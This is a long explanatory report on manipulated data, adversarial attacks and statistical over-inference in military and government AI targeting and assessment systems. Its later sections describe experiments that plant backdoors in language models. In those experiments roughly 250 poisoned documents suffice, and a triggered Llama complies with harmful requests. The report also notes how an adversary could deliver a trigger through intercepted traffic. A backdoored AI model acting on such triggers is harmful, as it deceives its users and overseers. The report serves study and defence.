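# Manipulated data and misread outputs in military and government AI

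## How data becomes a decision in military and government AI

Armed forces and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence and assess people. Much of this software gives assessments or recommendations to a person, who takes the formal decision to strike a building, hold a traveller or refuse a benefit. Such software is usually called a decision support system, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines as a computerised tool that informs human decisions with analyses, recommendations and predictions. As Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*, the systems of the 1970s ran on intricate decision trees that people wrote by hand, whereas current ones draw patterns from large volumes of data. This reliance on data gives adversaries a new way to manipulate the systems, and it means that bad data can cause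 errors even when no adversary is involved.

Two things can go wrong between the data and the decision. The data can be false, either because someone falsified them or because the world has changed since they were recorded. The people who read the output can also conclude more from it than the data and the system's error rates support, which is called over-inference.

Suppose an army is hunting for missile launchers, and its opponent parks three plywood launchers in the yard of a grain warehouse. A detection model marks them as launchers on a drone image, with a score of 0.91. The analyst takes this to mean there is a 91% probability that the warehouse is a missile depot, and proposes it as a target. The score meant only that the shapes in the yard resembled the launchers in the model's training images. The decoys made the yard appear to hold launchers, and the analyst wrongly extended that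 finding to the building and the people working inside.

### The chain from sensor to action

The chain begins with collection. A drone photographs the yard, while other sensors pick up radio traffic, phone metadata or the positions of ships. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the US military's Maven system searches data from satellites, drones, other military sensors, social media and commercial data brokers. An adversary can falsify any of this at the source with decoys, false signals or planted posts. Accurate data can also go out of date, since a photograph shows the yard at one moment and the next clear satellite pass may come days later. The easiest misreading at this stage is to treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing is there. If no image shows workers at the warehouse, the reason may be that the drone only flew at night.

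Next, an annotator draws a box round a shape in the image and labels it "launcher". The annotator can mislabel the shape deliberately or by mistake, and the whole set of labels becomes less useful when the enemy changes its vehicles. Each label is one person's judgement of an image, but once it is in a dataset it looks like a fact about the yard.

The warehouse also has a database entry with coordinates, a category and, if the staff were careful, a date and a source. An intruder can alter or delete the entry. It can also become stale without tampering, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is. For example, the opponent's army might have stored shells there ten years ago and since sold the building to a grain merchant, without anyone updating the record. Users go wrong when they treat an old entry as current, or count two entries as independent confirmation when both come from the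 same report. To notice either mistake, they need the record's provenance, the history of where it came from and who has changed it.

Engineers use the labelled examples to train a model, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Whoever controls some of the examples can influence what the model learns. Training data also go out of date in their own way. A model that learned launchers from summer photographs may fail in snow, a mismatch between training and use that engineers call distribution shift. Figures about training invite over-reading too. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile whose algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which sounds like a great deal until one does the sum that Wood and colleagues did: at cinema speed it comes to less than ten hours of footage. (Well-chosen stills carry more information than film, so the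 comparison is a little harsh.)

After training, the model processes live input, which consists of new images, signals and documents. Disguises and decoys take effect at this stage. A delayed video feed can be out of date within minutes if the vehicles it shows drive off, and a user who believes the feed is live will misread even a correct detection.

The output may be a box on the image with a score beside it, or a symbol on a map. If somebody has planted hidden behaviour in the model, a chosen trigger can make the output wrong. A symbol can also stay on the map after the vehicle has gone. A score of 0.91 looks like a probability, but it is one only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 91% of the objects it scores at 0.91 really are launchers. Many models are not well calibrated, and calibration measured on test images may not hold when an opponent uses decoys.

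Output inference is the step from a system's output to what its users conclude and do. It usually contains several smaller steps. "These shapes resemble launchers" becomes "there are launchers in the yard", then "the warehouse is a depot", then "we may attack the warehouse". The model assessed only the resemblance. An adversary who knows what the analysts expect can supply evidence to fit, and the analysts' knowledge of the area may be years old. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the US military by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes two habits that make this step less reliable: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs, and confirmation bias, a readiness to accept whatever matches prior expectations.

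The last step is the action. Even a correct assessment can be out of date by then, because people may arrive at the warehouse between the decision and the strike. The action also produces new data. If staff record "depot destroyed" based on the original target file, any error in that file goes back into the database as a confirmed case, and perhaps into the next training set.

Civil agencies follow much the same steps with different data. A welfare office collects payslips and identity photographs, and a contractor's model scores each application. An official then reads a high score as a finding of fraud, although the score may be high only because the applicant moved house.

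### Forms of manipulation

The most widely used vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's aims, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, extract secrets from it, or make it produce the attacker's preferred answer. NIST calls forcing a wrong answer an integrity violation, and this aim bears most directly on false targets and false accusations.

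In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. The crudest version is label flipping, for example labelling pictures of launchers as lorries. An attacker who can't change the labels can still poison a model by choosing which samples it receives, as when malware authors submit files to a service that labels them automatically. Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Poisoning that targets a few cases is much harder to detect, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging to defend against". They also concede that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world, since the attacker needs a way into the training process. The real incidents they list involved systems that kept learning after release: Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's spam filter and the malware-sharing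 service VirusTotal. This matters to armed forces because the ability to retrain a system as conditions change is one of the selling points of AI decision support.

Language models add another vulnerability because many of them look up documents before answering. An attacker who can slip a document into the collection can steer the answer without changing the model. Researchers have shown that a single crafted document can be enough.

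A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then misclassified any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The attacker usually has to corrupt the training data and later put the trigger in front of the camera. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, so ordinary testing is a poor way to find the fault. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a military model that passes its tests and then, under the trigger conditions, directs attacks at allied forces. They base this concern on experiments with advanced models, not on any known military case.

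Evasion changes a model's input without changing the model. Researchers have defeated road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. The plywood launchers are also an example of evasion, since they exploit a finished model. Outside the laboratory, the methods are often cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me, which several US states' workforce agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or images and videos of other people. The aim was to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The figure counts only attempts that the company caught, so it doesn't show how often people succeeded. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

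Spoofing means sending false signals that a sensor accepts as real, such as a false satellite-navigation position or a false ship track. NIST's index of attacks has no entry for it, presumably because the deception happens in the receiver, before any model is involved. The distinction hardly matters to a commander, since a model that works perfectly on a false position still puts the ship in the wrong place. The taxonomy also excludes flaws that no attacker caused, such as the ten-year-old depot record, although that record could lead to the same strike as a forged one.

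### Systems in use in late 2026

Militaries now depend so heavily on such data that *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) describes corrupting it as a possible military strategy in its own right. The countries it lists as adopting AI decision support include the United States, Russia, China and Israel.

The largest system that the public knows much about is the US Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme to detect and track objects in surveillance footage and spare analysts from watching screens all day. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley clicked on an item in the display ("Magically, it becomes a detection") and moved the detection into a workflow.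 The software then proposed courses of action, including which weapon or aircraft to use, and the user could choose one and send it for execution. The system therefore produces several kinds of output, from marked objects to options for attacking them. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded from the video of the demonstration that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

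A Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Using fewer systems saves time, but it may also remove a check, because an analyst with several separate systems could notice when their data conflicted.

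Ukraine's Delta is a battle-management system that gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map. Its basic output is a symbol at a position. The US company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a narrower tool, face recognition software that matches a photograph to images from the internet. The company says these include about two billion images from Russian social media. Another US firm, Primer, markets software that filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it and condenses it into bullet points. Wood and colleagues observe that a face-matching system can pick the wrong person, while a speech system may flag a harmless local expression as suspect.

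According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender system combines a person's calling patterns, messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score, ranks people by it and flags the highest for possible lethal action. People who flee fighting also change residence often, so a high score could in principle reflect displacement as well as membership of an armed group. A companion system, Gospel, locates and evaluates buildings, tunnels, bridges and power installations. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mostly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. One told +972 Magazine, as quoted in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp". Israel says that a human operator must approve every lethal action, which can be true even if operators often approve targets with little scrutiny.

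Large language models add the written summary. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on classified networks, as Just Security reported in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). The military had already built Anthropic's model Claude into its classified systems, and the Brennan Center reports that Claude speeds up target analysis and simulates battlefield scenarios inside Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a future system in which an analyst asks for targets and receives a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. A prose summary may include none of these details, in which case the reader has to open the underlying reports to learn whether a sentence depends on that morning's satellite image or on a planted document.

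### "Inference" in computer security

Output inference concerns what a system's own users come to believe, whereas security engineers use "inference" for attacks that steal secrets from a system. In a membership inference attack, an outsider queries a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Property inference reveals facts about the training data as a whole, and a related attack, model extraction, recovers details of the model itself. An intelligence agency has reason to fear all of these, since they could expose which people or sites it has been watching, and an attacker can use an extracted copy of a model to practice evading it. Protecting a model against these attacks does not stop it from misleading its own users.

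### Ethical stakes

These errors are an ethical matter as well as a technical one, because they can lead a state to kill people, detain them or refuse them help on a false basis. The state wrongs these people even if every official acted in good faith. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian buildings from military targets, and to attack only the military targets. They must also take feasible precautions, including verifying the target and minimising harm to civilians. *Bombing Clouds* (ICT4Peace, 2026) warns that AI-assisted targeting can leave humans formally involved while eroding the judgement that the law requires of them.

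The people affected also have little chance to correct the record. A refused applicant may have a right of appeal, but using it well requires knowing that a score played a part and which record produced it. People on a military target list normally do not know they are on it, and if they did, secrecy rules would keep the evidence from them. The grain merchant could prove with a single deed of sale that the army left years ago, but nobody will ask for it.

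## What theory says about false data and unsupported conclusions

The analyst who took three plywood launchers for a missile depot accepted false data and drew a conclusion it did not support. Theory addresses both mistakes. Computer scientists have worked out how little false data it takes to mislead a model and how well an attacker can hide the interference. Statisticians have worked out what a reader may conclude from an output when the system sometimes errs and its target is rare. These results cannot show how often armies make such mistakes, but they do show which errors to expect and how large they can get.

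### How a few false points move a learned rule

Suppose a sensor returns 100 readings, of which 99 are 0 and one is 100. Their mean is 1, and their median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 0. If an adversary raises the reading of 100 to 10,000, the mean rises to 100 and the median stays at 0. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) gives the general rule that changing one value can shift a mean by any amount, while a median withstands changes to almost half the values.

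Many learned rules use averages. A crude classifier that sorts vehicles by length, for example, might average the lorries in its training data (8 metres) and the launchers (12 metres), and draw the line halfway between, at 10 metres. Suppose an adversary adds five false records to 100 genuine lorry records, each labelled "lorry" and giving a length of 50 metres. This raises the average lorry length to 10 metres and moves the line to 11, so the classifier labels a 10.8-metre launcher as a lorry, even though fewer than 5% of the lorry records are false. If the engineers had used medians, the line would not have moved.

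A single absurd value, such as a 50-metre lorry, is easy to spot. False records are easier to hide when each one contains more measurements, and an image contains thousands. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the records, each with d measurements, can move the mean by roughly ε√d standard deviations. Small deviations in each measurement add up, so genuine records typically lie about √d standard deviations from the centre, and a false record can lie just as far out without looking odd. The false records move the mean because they all deviate in the same direction, while the genuine records scatter in all directions and largely cancel out. With 10,000 measurements per record and 1% of the records false, the mean moves by about one standard deviation.

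A defender can search for a direction in which the data spread out more than they should, as defences for deep networks often do. But the attacker may choose the direction after seeing the data. NIST notes that this screening works better when the attacker controls a large share of the training set and less well against stealthy attacks. The attacker therefore has to weigh a stronger attack against a higher risk of discovery.

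### Poisoning and evasion as optimisation problems

In the formal version of poisoning, the attacker adds false records P to honest data D. The engineers then train the model, which means choosing the settings θ that give the smallest error on D and P together. The attacker wants the trained model to do as badly as possible on a set of clean cases, V:

*Choose P to maximise Error(V, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises Error(D + P, θ).*

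*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, calls this a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. Every change to P changes what the engineers' training will produce. The attacker therefore trains a copy of the model, alters the false records in whichever direction raises the error most, and repeats both steps. This takes a lot of computation for deep networks, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a shortcut that approximates the answer without solving the inner problem each time. The same survey notes that the method can be adapted to targeted attacks, such as one on photographs of a single warehouse.

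To predict θ\*, the attacker needs some knowledge of the honest data and the training method, which a foreign army would not normally have. Attackers usually design the false records against a substitute model instead and hope that the records also work on the real one.

For evasion, *DeepFool* (2015) defines the attack as the smallest change r to an input x that alters its label:

*Find the smallest r for which label(x + r) ≠ label(x).*

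A very small r can be enough, because a model's score adds up contributions from every pixel. Thousands of changes too faint to see can together change the label if they all push the score in the same direction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. For an input of d values, a change about 1/√d the size of the input flips the label with a probability of at least 95%, and a single step of a standard optimisation method finds it. For an image of a million values, that is a change of one part in a thousand, give or take a constant factor.

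The theorem applies to networks with random weights, before any training. It therefore suggests that the weakness doesn't come only from poor training data, but it doesn't show how a trained launcher detector behaves. It also assumes the attacker can adjust every pixel. An army working with plywood and paint can make only much coarser changes, and it has to fool a camera whose angle and height it doesn't control.

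### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because they seldom include the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases a backdoor can be undetectable, meaning that no test that runs in a realistic time can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one.

Their most general construction works on any classifier, provided the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The malicious trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. In an image, the signature could sit in the last digits of the pixel values. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier and returns whatever answer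 the trainer chose. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger this even once. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.

They also proved a version in which the tester can inspect all the model's weights and its training data. The trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems, some about high-dimensional lattices, that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. But this proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than the models in a current targeting system. NIST calls these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which overstates the result, since a tester with unlimited computing power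 could find them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since proved, for a restricted class of deep networks, a stronger form of undetectability that holds regardless of the tester's computing power.

All these constructions need a dishonest trainer. An outsider who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data is in a weaker position, as Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on the attacker's examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, then training on similar examples will teach a defender's model to recognise it too. The defender needs access to the model's internals and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. This is hard to achieve, because an army that has never seen the trigger at work has no examples. Kaneko also proved only that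 the defender can reconstruct the trigger from such examples, not that the defender can notice that a backdoor exists. Still, the contrast suggests that armed forces should worry more about who trained a model than about who might have planted pictures on the internet.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of its inputs wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. The random number makes any one query unlikely to land on a corrupted input, and taking the majority answer over many repetitions makes errors rarer still. This method can also clean a machine-learning model if the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close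 to a linear function, but deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher has no obvious structure of that kind.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A model's output can still be misleading when nobody has tampered with the model. For example, a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people includes 10,000 combatants. If a classifier catches 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it flags 9,000 combatants and 99,000 other people, so only 8.3% of the people it flags are combatants.

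The classifier gives the right answer for 90% of the population, but that doesn't show how many of its flags are correct. A program that never flagged anybody would be right for 99% of the population. The share of flags that are correct, which is what matters to the person on the list, depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common combatants are among the people scanned. If the same classifier scanned 1,000 people at a barracks gate, half of them combatants, it would flag 450 combatants and 50 others, so 90% of its flags would be correct.

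Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. Before any flag, the odds that a person is a combatant are 1 to 99. A flag is nine times as likely for a combatant (90%) as for anyone else (10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine. The odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8.3%.

Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more than catching more combatants. At a rate of 1%, the classifier wrongly flags 9,900 people and the share of correct flags rises to 47.6%. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the same point about network security in 2000, when he warned that false alarms would overwhelm intrusion detection systems. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear idea of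 what a low false-alarm rate was.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cites a real case with similar numbers, breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women tested have the disease. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women, so only about 7% of the women who test positive once have cancer. A positive mammogram normally leads to further tests, though, which can be largely independent of the first.

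A system that requires many suspicious signs at once can still flag many innocent people. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a civil surveillance system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person matches each attribute with a probability of 0.5%, and the chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But an innocent person matches five of the 1,000 on average, and a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. Collecting more data makes this worse unless someone raises the threshold. By the same formula, doubling the attributes to 2,000 and leaving the threshold at 15 would produce more than 80,000 false alerts.

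Manipulation makes all these figures less reliable, and it may go undetected. Suppose the 10,000 combatants learn which habits get them flagged, and the classifier now catches only 45% of the combatants. The number of flags falls only from 108,000 to 103,500, but the share of flags that are correct falls by almost half, to 4.3%. Someone who monitors only the number of flags would have no reason to suspect this.

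### Two systems with one source

The natural remedy is to have a second system check the 108,000 people flagged by the first. If it also flags 90% of combatants and 10% of others, and its errors are independent of the first system's, it keeps 8,100 combatants and 9,900 others. The share of flagged people who are combatants then rises from 8.3% to 45%. But if both systems rely on the same faulty record, such as a phone number attributed to the wrong person, the second only repeats the first one's error. Real pairs of systems probably fall between these two cases.

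| How the second system works | People both systems flag | Combatants among them | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges everyone independently | 18,000 | 8,100 | 45% |
| Repeats the first system for half the people, judges the rest independently | 63,000 | 8,550 | 13.6% |
| Draws on the same record for everyone | 108,000 | 9,000 | 8.3% |

In the middle row, the two systems overlap for only half the people, but this still removes most of the benefit of having a second system. An analyst who sees two matching flags cannot tell whether the person is in the half where the systems overlap.

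Separate models can share a source of error without anyone intending it. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the chance that several models, each accurate on its own, all fail on the same case. If three models each err 10% of the time and have separate training data, all three would err together 0.1% of the time. If they share training data, all three may err together as often as 10% of the time. When the fault lies in the data, retraining on the same sample helps little, and the remedy is more data. Suppose one vehicle in a thousand is an unusual irrigation rig that resembles a launcher. A random sample of 1,000 vehicles has a 37% chance of containing none of these rigs, and every model trained on that sample may then make the same mistake. With 5,000 vehicles, the chance falls below 1%.

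The best figures on how much real systems' errors overlap come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the one third that random guessing would give. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for buying two good models to check each other. But these were exam questions, and the errors of an image detector and a phone-tracking system, for example, could overlap much less.

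*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that models may agree more than chance predicts because some questions are hard for all of them, so any measure of excess agreement depends on the chosen baseline. This choice matters less to an analyst counting flags. If two systems both mistake a good decoy for a launcher, the second flag is weak evidence, whether the cause is shared training data or the quality of the decoy. An adversary who understands this will build a decoy that also gives off heat, so that the camera and the thermal sensor agree.

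### Old records

If 2% of sites change use each year, 98% of unchecked records are still right after one year, 98% of 98% after two years, and 0.98⁷, or 87%, after seven. About 13% of records that nobody has checked for seven years are therefore wrong. A ten-year-old record, like the one that lists the grain warehouse as an ammunition store, has an 18% chance of being wrong. Sites change use faster in war. If 10% change each year, more than half the records are wrong after seven years.

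This assumes that sites change at a steady rate and never change back, which is not quite true. The 2% rate is a larger source of uncertainty, because it probably differs a great deal between an airfield and a rented office. A list of 1,000 sites from seven-year-old files would contain about 130 errors, and nothing in the files would show which records were wrong. A new satellite photograph may not help either, if it shows only that a building still stands where the file puts it.

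The slowest-changing data may be the most dangerous in this respect. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press monograph, Pfaff (2026) describes a "foundational" layer of maps, strategic intelligence and other reference data that changes more slowly than the rest and supports everything built on it. If the targeting software and the officer who checks its proposals both rely on the same entry in that layer, their agreement is no evidence that the entry is still true.

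### Calibration and changed conditions

Good calibration lets a user read a score as a probability, but it does not ensure that the scores distinguish combatants from other people. A model that gave every person in the hypothetical population a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find a combatant.

Calibration also depends on how common the target is in the test images. Suppose half of the engineers' test images showed launchers, and nine in ten of the images that scored 0.9 did. A score of 0.9 raised the odds from even to 9 to 1, so it multiplies the odds by nine. If the army then uses the model in a district where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99. The probability that the vehicle is a launcher is then 8.3%, although the screen still shows 0.9.

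The standard guarantees of learning theory assume that training examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. When they don't, a low error rate on test images doesn't guarantee a low error rate on later images. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can occur when the base rate changes or when snow covers the vehicles. An indicator can also change its meaning, as frequent changes of address do once civilians start to flee.

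Software cannot always recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to score them, though it would help if it could. NIST reports a proof by Fang and colleagues that reliable detection is impossible when unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones, and a good decoy is designed to overlap with the training images. NIST also cites the computer scientist Florian Tramèr, who showed that detecting inputs an attacker has altered is generally as hard as classifying them correctly despite the alteration.

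Even a calibrated score applies only to the question the model answered. Suppose an attack on the warehouse is justified only if four things are true: the shapes are launchers, the launchers work, the building serves them, and the army still uses it. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. An analyst who still uses the original 0.9 for the final conclusion has over-inferred, though no single step looks reckless.

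Pfaff argues that calibration gives people the least reason to trust an output when it concerns the future or the enemy's intentions. Nobody can check such an assessment in advance, and people may still dispute it afterwards, because the best available plan can fail and a plan can succeed by coincidence. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which may not. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, but working out why it is there is often a mystery. He also warns of staff who treat probability as certainty, a mistake that good calibration does not prevent.

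### The missing numbers

The example stipulated 10,000 combatants, but in a real war nobody has counted them. Armed groups hide their members, and officials may disagree about who belongs to one. The result depends heavily on this number. With 1,000 combatants in the population, only 0.9% of the classifier's flags would be correct, and with 50,000 the share would be 32%. Using the flags themselves to estimate the base rate could greatly overstate it. An army that flagged 108,000 people in a million might conclude that nearly 11% of the population were combatants, more than ten times the true share in the example.

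The error rates are almost as hard to find. Measuring them requires a group of people whose status is known from other evidence. The fighters in such a group will mostly be ones the army has captured or identified, and they may differ from those still hiding. The formulas also treat errors as accidents, but an opponent will try to cause them where they do the most damage.

These calculations also leave out human review, which could have a large effect. If a reviewer cleared nine in ten of the 99,000 wrongly flagged people and kept every combatant on the list, the share of combatants on the list would rise from 8.3% to 47.6%. A reviewer who only reread the record the software had used would clear almost none of the wrongly flagged people.

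## Experiments that corrupt data or deceive sensors

The theoretical results show that a small amount of false data can mislead a model, but not how much it would take to mislead a real one or how an attacker would insert it. Since 2025, researchers have measured the amount needed for language models quite precisely. There is less evidence on cameras and other sensors. All these results depend heavily on the attacker's access to the dataset or model. Experimenters usually have that access already, while a foreign army would have to break in.

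### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

A language model first learns from a huge body of mostly public text, in a stage called pretraining. Before 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text to corrupt a model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in 2024 by corrupting 0.1% of the pretraining text. Larger models learn from more text, so on this assumption an attacker would need more documents as models grow, and the attack would soon become impractical.

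In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in what were then the largest pretraining experiments of this kind. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They trained each combination three times with different random starts, for a total of 72 models.

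The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. The team measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

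The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, about as much text as three or four novels. The table compares this with the older assumption, and its last column gives the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the training text.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
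|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The amount of clean text probably matters so little because none of it contains the trigger, which leaves the poisoned documents as the only examples of what follows the phrase. When an attacker falsifies the lengths of lorries, by contrast, the false values are averaged with all the honest ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution by clean text.

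The researchers checked the result with other backdoors. In one test, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to comply with harmful requests when they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team could train only through OpenAI's public service. The fine-tuned Llama model still refused harmful requests that included a similar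 but incorrect phrase, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model trained on clean data.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that are easy to measure. A model that leaves one brigade out of its summaries would be more useful to an adversary, but the study did not test whether producing one takes more documents. The largest model was also small by commercial standards. The trend across the four model sizes gives some reason to think that a few hundred documents would be enough for a much larger one, but this is an extrapolation.

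Souly and colleagues did not estimate what the attack would cost. Writing three novels' worth of text costs very little, so the expense would be in getting it into the training set. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would come to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the attacker would still control a larger share than the 0.00016% that was enough for the attack on the 13-billion-parameter model.

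The attacker doesn't need access to a classified network to target a military system, because the commercial language models that the Pentagon runs on such networks were trained on public text before they were installed there. But the attacker can't tell whether the developer collected the planted documents or filtered them out, and can test the trigger only on the public version of the model, if there is one. The attacker also has to get the trigger phrase into the input of the military's copy. This is easier with an intelligence tool than with most software, since an adversary can put the phrase into radio traffic that it expects the other side to intercept.

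Secret fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach. The attacker would need an insider or a place among the outside contractors who often supply such data. Souly and colleagues say attackers might infiltrate these contractors, but note that researchers have studied how feasible this is much less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning web data.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

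A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive everything the developer does afterwards, including training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tested only part of this, by poisoning Pythia and then training it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but not in a simple way. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

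Two earlier experiments tested whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that trigger gibberish survived two standard kinds, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less text than usual for their size. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. But they inserted the backdoors after pretraining, so the result may not apply to backdoors planted through documents on the web.

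Nobody in these studies followed a poisoned document from a web page to a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". Their experiments give strong evidence that planting a backdoor takes little effort, but don't show how often one would reach a customer. An armed force could train the model further on clean data to try to remove any backdoor, but ordinary tests would not show whether this had worked.

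### False facts that the benchmarks missed

An attacker can also make a model less truthful about a subject without using a trigger. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues tried this with medicine in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, their hospital, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

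*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data led to a 4.8% rise in harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them, and describes the process as cheap and technically simple. The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that relied on those scores to choose a model would have had no reason to prefer a clean one.

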